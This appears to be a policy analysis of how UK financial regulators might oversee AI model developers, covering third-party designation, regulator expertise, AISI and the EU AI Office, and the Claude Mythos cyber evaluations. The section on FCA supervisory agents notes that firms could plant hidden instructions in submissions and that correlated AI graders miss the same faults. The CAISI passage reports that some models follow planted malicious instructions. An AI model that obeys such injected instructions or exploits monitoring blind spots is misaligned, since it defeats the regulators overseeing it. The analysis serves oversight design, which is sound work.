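The EU acted before Britain and designated more suppliers. It named 19 technology and services companies under its Digital Operational Resilience Act in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026). They included the Amazon, Google and Microsoft companies that Britain later chose, as well as Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and several telecoms and consulting firms. As in Britain, none of them mainly develops general-purpose models.

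The EU could draw on its registers of IT contracts, whose British equivalent hasn't started yet. Its list of suppliers is longer, but its oversight isn't necessarily stricter. One of the three European supervisory authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose daily penalties on a supplier that doesn't cooperate, but it can only make recommendations on resilience. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service. The British regulators, by contrast, can give the supplier a binding order.

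Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the UK process as more flexible than the EU's, partly because its timetable is indicative. This flexibility helps if a supplier needs more time to provide evidence, but it also makes delay easier.

A company on both lists could face two sets of tests and reports about the same data centres. The British regulators intend to accept information that a supplier has already given to foreign authorities, provided the information meets British standards, and they may invite those authorities to observe exercises.

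### Whether to designate a model developer

Designation would give the regulators a legal right to answers from a developer, which they lack for most developers. The developer would have to tell them about significant changes to its systemic services, show that it manages changes safely, and report serious disruptions. The regulators could ask once on behalf of all thirty banks. They could do so even if the developer were American, because the rules can apply to designated suppliers based overseas, as JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties* points out.

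However, the legal test concerns services that a supplier provides to financial firms. A developer that sells its model directly to large banks clearly provides such a service, but one whose model reaches them inside vendors' products might argue that the vendors provide it. The Treasury would also need evidence that the model's failure could threaten the financial system, and late complaint letters wouldn't be enough. The register due in March 2027 may not supply that evidence, because it will leave out arrangements that firms don't consider material.

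Cost is another objection. In November 2026 the regulators asked how they should recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, with replies due by 19 January 2027. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) says they want views on the principles for charging, what measure to base fees on, the fee model and how to calculate what each supplier owes. They have also asked suppliers, including companies that think they may be designated next, for figures on their income from systemic services.

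Regulators could easily base a payments company's fee on its income if it sells only to banks. But an AI developer receives part of its income from finance through vendors and cloud hosts, and may not know how much. However the fee is calculated, suppliers will probably pass some of it on to their customers. When the regulators consulted on the original rules, suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from suppliers. Banks may be less enthusiastic about this if it raises the prices they pay.

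Developers would also face overlapping rules. Under the AI Act, the largest must already give the EU information about testing and serious incidents. A British regulator could reuse some of this information, but would still need to ask how a model's failure would affect British banks. The regulators don't usually recommend suppliers for designation if another authority already oversees their resilience, but no British authority oversees the resilience of model developers.

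Buyers could also mistake designation for approval, despite the minister's letter. A vendor could advertise that its assistant runs on a model "overseen by the Bank of England", and a small bank might then test it less carefully. The rules limit how suppliers refer to their status in public, but buyers could still take that status as a sign of approval. If buyers then favoured designated developers, the sector would become more dependent on a few models.

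The regulators could learn a lot before the Treasury designates any more suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out models as well as computers, and the regulators can already ask those companies which models financial firms use through their clouds, what the firms use them for, and how much spare capacity the clouds would have if one model disappeared. The answers would not cover models that firms buy directly from a developer, so the regulators would have to ask the largest banks about those contracts.

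If the answers showed that payments or trading at several large banks depended on one model, the case for designating its developer would be strong despite the burden. A short agreement to give notice of changes and explain faults would probably achieve most of the benefit if thirty banks were using the model only to draft letters. If the developer refused to sign, the regulators would have a better argument for asking the Treasury or Parliament for more power.

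## Regulators' own expertise and help from bodies that can inspect

Suppose twenty banks report changed drafts in the same week, the FCA asks the developer why, and the developer replies that it retrained a self-harm filter and that its tests found no loss of quality. Someone at the FCA then has to judge whether the retrained filter explains the holding replies and decide which test results to ask for next. If nobody there can do that, the FCA has to take the developer's word or find someone who knows more about the model.

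### From the 2024 strategies to the 2026 plans

In early 2024 the UK government wrote to 13 regulators (listed by LexBlog), asking them to publish their approach to AI by 30 April. Each was to set out the AI risks in its sector and compare its current capability with what it thought it needed, according to the government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI*. The law firm Osborne Clarke found that the regulators' engagement varied widely. The energy regulator, Ofgem, was among the less advanced, and the firm described its work as just beginning.

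The government had announced £10 million that February to help regulators develop research and practical tools. If the 13 had shared it equally, each would have received about £770,000, enough to employ four specialists for two years at £95,000 a year each. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" in May 2024. The government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). It is hard to trace what the £10 million paid for.

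On 28 January 2026 ministers wrote again, this time to 19 regulators. According to the reply from Breeden and Woods (2026), then the Bank of England deputy governors responsible for financial stability and for the PRA, ministers asked for a plan for enabling safe AI innovation and an annual report on how the regulator's approach had helped innovation and growth. A regulator answering those requests has less reason to list what it can't do than one answering the 2024 letter.

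The table compares six regulators. The entries for the MHRA, the Information Commissioner and Ofgem come mainly from a survey that Bird & Bird published in early 2026.

| Regulator | Staff or teams | Tools | Testing facilities | Gap or difficulty | Models built elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank and PRA | PRA budget cut by 55 posts in 2025/26 | AI assistants; exploring language models for supervision | None of their own for AI | Old technology slows data projects | Firm responsible; direct oversight of critical third parties |
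| FCA | AI Lab | Exploring AI agents to monitor markets | Supercharged Sandbox, AI Live Testing | May need its own ability to assess models | Firm responsible; direct oversight of critical third parties |
| MHRA | Airlock team, with the NHS and approved bodies | – | AI Airlock | Device law not yet updated for AI | Manufacturer responsible |
| Ofcom | Over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI | Over a dozen AI trials | Online Safety Technology Lab | Needs more AI training for staff | Online service responsible |
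| Information Commissioner | Audit and sandbox teams | Voluntary audits | Sandbox, including personalised AI | Unclear who is responsible for data when AI agents share it | Seeks assurances from developers |
| Ofgem | AI Regulatory Labs | Guidance on AI risks and skills | Consulted on a technical sandbox | Liability; pricing algorithms that collude | Guidance for energy companies |

Ofcom gives the clearest headcount of AI experts, and says many of them have built AI tools themselves. These experts also have to cover telecoms, radio spectrum, post and online safety. The Competition and Markets Authority has an 80-person data and technology unit, according to Bird & Bird. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ofcom's is for people with a particular skill and the Authority's is for everyone in one department.

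In its annual report, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) says it cut budgeted headcount by 4%, from an implied total of about 1,400 posts. Its governing committee concluded that its resources were adequate. But the report also says that the Bank of England's programme to replace obsolete technology will limit how fast the regulator can improve its use of data, and that a planned supervisory platform had reached only the proof-of-concept stage.

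The PRA is also moving all firms to a two-year cycle of review meetings. It says this lets supervisors and firms focus their resources better, which is plausible for a small building society whose business barely changes. But a vendor could run the complaints assistant on two or three different models between meetings, so supervisors need another way to hear about the changes.

The Information Commissioner's audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools show that a regulator can find problems without inspecting a model. The audits, which the companies agreed to, found that some tools let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity. The auditors needed to know what data the tools collected and what employers could do with it, but they didn't need the models' weights. According to Bird & Bird, the Commissioner made about 300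 recommendations and the companies accepted all of them.

The Commissioner also planned to get assurances from the developers of general-purpose models that they safeguard the personal data used in training. That is more direct contact with developers than most sector regulators have. But an assurance is still the developer's own account, so someone has to be able to test it, for example by trying to make the model output personal details from its training data.

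Ofgem has made some progress since 2024. It published guidance in May 2025 and consulted on a technical sandbox that July. It also runs regular sessions in which energy companies check real or hypothetical uses of AI against the rules. Bird & Bird still conclude that some regulators lack the resources and technical expertise to address AI meaningfully.

Even the FCA, which has done more testing than most regulators, may have to rely too much on other people's assessments. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA consider building a team within its AI Lab to evaluate models and systems independently of firms and their suppliers. The team would work with developers and researchers, run practical tests where appropriate and publish what it learned, but it wouldn't certify models.

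A small team could define what makes a holding reply harmful, write difficult test letters and challenge a developer's explanation. It couldn't check every model that British firms use, and if it started issuing certificates, banks would be tempted to stop doing their own testing.

### The FCA's plan to supervise with AI agents

The FCA also intends to use AI agents itself. In June 2026 its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that it was exploring them as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it has a billion rows of data a day to search for signs of abuse. In October it announced plans to become an "agentic regulator". Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that it wants to automate more of its supervisory work, analyse what firms are doing and intervene sooner.

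According to Mills, such agents could sort the documents that firms submit, compare the evidence with the FCA's expectations, draft requests for more information and track unresolved problems. They could also monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in near real time.

This last use could detect a model update whose effects look trivial at any single firm. An agent that read every bank's weekly count of holding replies could spot a rise at twenty banks within days. The banks would have to report those counts in the same format, which Mills expects to take small firms longer.

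Mills would let the FCA's agents recommend and prepare actions, but would leave decisions to people. This limit is sensible, but supervisors may approve the agents' drafts as carelessly as bank staff approve letters.

The agents could also make the FCA dependent on the companies whose models it is trying to oversee. Suppose a bank uses an AI grader to look for bad letters, the FCA checks the same letters with its own grader, and each grader misses one bad letter in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same bad letter one time in a hundred. If the two graders run on the same model and always miss the same letters, the FCA will catch none of the bad letters the bank missed.

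In general, if each grader misses a share *p* of bad letters and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation between the graders' misses | Share of bad letters both miss | Missed letters out of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 22 |
| 1 | 10% | 40 |

The FCA could reduce the overlap by using a different developer's model, though two models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. It could estimate how correlated the graders' mistakes are by giving both graders letters with known faults. It should also have staff read some letters that both graders passed, since comparing the graders won't reveal errors that both missed.

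If the FCA's agents ran on the same model as thirty banks, an outage would also leave supervisors without their tools when they most needed them. The FCA would need a fallback for its own work, as it expects banks to have for theirs.

Supervisory agents also have to read documents written by the firms they supervise. A dishonest firm could hide instructions to the agent in a submission, and an honest but careful firm could learn which phrases the agent accepts. An agent is easier to study in this way than a human supervisor because many firms can practise on it.

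A regulator's commercial relationship with an AI company could also affect its oversight. Rathi said Google would soon join Nvidia as a partner in the FCA's sandbox, and the FCA now helps to oversee Google's cloud company as a critical third party. Nothing suggests that the partnership has made the FCA more lenient. But if the FCA came to rely on one company's model for supervision, restricting that company's services to banks could mean that the FCA also had to replace the model it uses.

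### Who can look inside a model

#### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI has the technical staff and access to developers that sector regulators lack. Because that access is voluntary, a developer could withdraw it or allow less than AISI asks for.

AISI also chooses its own subjects. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious security risks and not on bias. A lender that wants to know whether a model treats applicants equally will probably have to test that itself. AISI is also unlikely to be watching for changes in how a model handles complaint letters.

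AISI can publish findings and advise other parts of government, but its promises to a developer may limit what it can tell the FCA about a particular model. The law also limits what the FCA can share with AISI. Under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, it is an offence for the FCA or the PRA to disclose confidential information they receive in their work, unless the people concerned consent or a legal exception applies. The FCA therefore couldn't simply send AISI complaints files from thirty banks and ask what was wrong with the model.

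A regulator could ask AISI a narrow question. For example, it could give AISI a set of invented letters that mention suicide and ask whether the current version of the model answers them differently from the version in service a month earlier. AISI could reply with a yes or no and the size of any difference, without revealing anything about the weights. AISI, the developers and the regulators could make a standing agreement on which questions AISI may answer.

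#### The EU AI Office

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, the legal power to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model, either through an ordinary interface or by technical means that include access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

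Article 75 lets national authorities benefit from those powers. Suppose Germany's financial regulator is investigating a credit-scoring product that a vendor built on someone else's model. The vendor is unable to supply information about the model, and the developer refuses to share it. If the regulator has made all appropriate efforts to get the information and still can't finish its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then provide, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant to whether the product breaks the Act.

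This is close to what a British sector regulator would want, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't help with the complaints assistant. The AI Office also decides what is relevant, and such an investigation would have little to enforce until the postponed high-risk duties begin.

The 2026 Omnibus, which also postponed those duties, amended a different part of Article 75. The original text let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The Commission proposed making the Office the only supervisor of most such systems, while leaving AI in medical devices and other regulated products to national authorities. The change matters for a developer's own chatbot, but it does little for a regulator examining a vendor's product built on another company's model, because that regulator still needs the 30-day route.

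National authorities must keep what they receive confidential, but the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a suitable agreement protects it. The Prudential Regulation Authority says the UK's financial regulators have already signed a memorandum with the European supervisory authorities on critical third parties. A similar agreement with the AI Office could help the FCA when a British and a German bank have the same problem, though the Office would decide what to send.

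#### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with American developers. It doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several open-weight DeepSeek models and found them much more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A British regulator could use that finding without asking permission.

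A British regulator has no right to CAISI's results on closed models. It would most likely get them through AISI, which agreed in 2024 to work with CAISI's predecessor and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with it before release. How much reaches the regulator this way may depend on American policy. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on developers' contact with the government before they release advanced models, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. The order followed in June and called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

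#### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the Competition and Markets Authority. It has no power to inspect a model. It is useful because its members have their own powers and employ experts.

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum launched an AI and Digital Hub in 2024 to give businesses free informal advice on questions that involved more than one regulator. By 2025, Ofcom planned to help develop a successor, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom's Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26*. In October 2025, the forum asked businesses what they found unclear about the rules for AI agents.

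The forum could do more about models that concern more than one of its members. If the Information Commissioner and the FCA were both looking at a model, they could agree on the questions and avoid sending the developer duplicate requests. Each would still need legal authority to pass on confidential answers. The MHRA, Ofgem and the PRA aren't members, although the Bank of England, which the PRA is part of, says it works closely with the forum. The forum could therefore easily miss a hospital's problem with the same model.

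### The May 2026 warning about cyber attacks

In spring 2026 the financial authorities had to respond to a model that they and most of the firms they supervise had no ordinary way to try. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did give AISI early access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *That Mythos moment* that AISI had run the same cyber tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

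The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a separate simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the equipment.

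The tests required a lot of computation. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process, so ten attempts at one simulation could use a billion. Few sector regulators have the staff to build such a simulation or a reason to keep one running.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, which a large bank should have.

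On 22 April an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the financial sector was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Three weeks later AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

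With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second. Completing the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, is better evidence of progress. AISI had also shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the latest models exceeded even the faster trend.

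On 15 May, two days after the new results, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement. The version on the FCA's website says that current models' cyber capabilities already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and that the models work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. It tells firms to make sure their boards understand the risk, fix software flaws faster, control who can access their systems, manage suppliers' weaknesses and prepare to recover from an attack. *Busy Week for AI* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, confirms that the statement adds no new requirements.

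The statement gives no test results of its own. AISI's published work supports much of the claim about skill and speed, since Mythos sometimes finished a job that AISI estimated would take an expert more than two working days. But AISI didn't test people and models side by side, and it hadn't tested the models against a defended bank. The authorities may also have seen unpublished evidence.

The claim about cost is harder to assess. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee in July that the models "can be costly to use at scale", which could deter attackers with little money. Both claims could be true if a model is cheaper than an expert for one attack but expensive to run against hundreds of targets. A bank deciding how much to spend on defence would want to know which situation it faces.

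The authorities were in a much better position to check the firms than the models. Supervisors can ask a bank how long it takes to fix a serious flaw, which old systems it still runs and when it last practised rebuilding them. Bailey's letter draws on such contact but reports only combined findings because each firm's details are confidential. On the models' abilities, he cites AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 and acknowledges that the Bank uses AISI's expertise. He also relies on the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, for intelligence about threats.

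British banks couldn't check their systems against Mythos. iTnews reported that in late May, about two weeks after the joint statement, Bailey said they still had no access. Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but Bailey thought the matter had become "somewhat caught up" in a process with the US administration. So when the industry group called the sector prepared in April, it could not have been relying on British banks' own tests with the model.

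The advice was still worth giving, because fixing flaws quickly is sensible whether or not Mythos can defeat a bank's defenders, and waiting for conclusive tests would have given attackers more time. The authorities needed AISI mainly to tell them how urgent the work was. They would need much stronger evidence to order a bank to switch off a product because of a fault in the model behind it.

The episode also shows that access depends heavily on goodwill. Anthropic chose to give AISI early access, and American officials could apparently delay the banks' access. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey called for stronger international coordination on testing such models before wider deployment. This coordination would help most if it also gave regulators outside the developer's home country a reliable way to get the results.

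### A central AI regulator or stronger sector regulators

Many people in Parliament think Britain relies too much on goodwill. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had already proposed a central AI Authority in a private member's bill first introduced in 2023. The authority would check that existing regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between their remits and accredit independent AI auditors.

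The government hasn't accepted either proposal. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has yet to introduce a general AI bill. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, defended the current system in the House of Lords, saying that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and that regulators could tailor their approach as the technology changed (quoted by Bird & Bird). After the committee called for a bill, the prime minister indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

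The case for a central regulator is partly that expertise is scarce. If 19 regulators each tried to hire five people who understand how general-purpose models work, they would need 95, and would compete for them with each other and with developers that pay far more. A single team of 40 could probably do more technical work. It could also connect odd results at a bank, a hospital and an energy supplier, and question the developer on behalf of all three.

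But a central team wouldn't know whether a bank's letter gave the right deadline for going to the ombudsman, or whether a missing symptom in a clinic note was dangerous. It would have to ask the FCA and the MHRA, which would still need staff who understood AI well enough to answer. Splitting the job might also lead each body to assume the other was watching. Both could investigate the same fault at a vendor, and a fault outside both remits could go unexamined.

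The wider FCA powers that Mills suggested would strengthen the sector regulator instead. They would suit finance, where the FCA already understands the products and the harm they can do. But they wouldn't help the MHRA oversee the same model. If Parliament gave every sector regulator similar powers, a developer could receive nineteen requests for the same document.

Parliament could combine the two approaches by giving a central office power over developers and leaving sector regulators in charge of how firms use the models. The office could obtain documents, test models and require notice of important changes. It would also have to answer a sector regulator's reasoned question within a fixed time, as the AI Office does under Article 75, but the questions would not be limited to high-risk systems. The FCA could then find out whether a safeguard had changed without learning how it worked,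 and decide for itself what the banks should do.

AISI is the obvious candidate because it already has the staff and the tests. However, developers may share less with it if it gains legal powers to punish them. Parliament could let AISI keep testing by agreement and give a separate office the power to compel answers if an agreement fails. It would also have to decide who pays. A levy on developers would spare small firms the cost, but collecting it from a company with no British office would raise the same jurisdiction problem that regulators face now.
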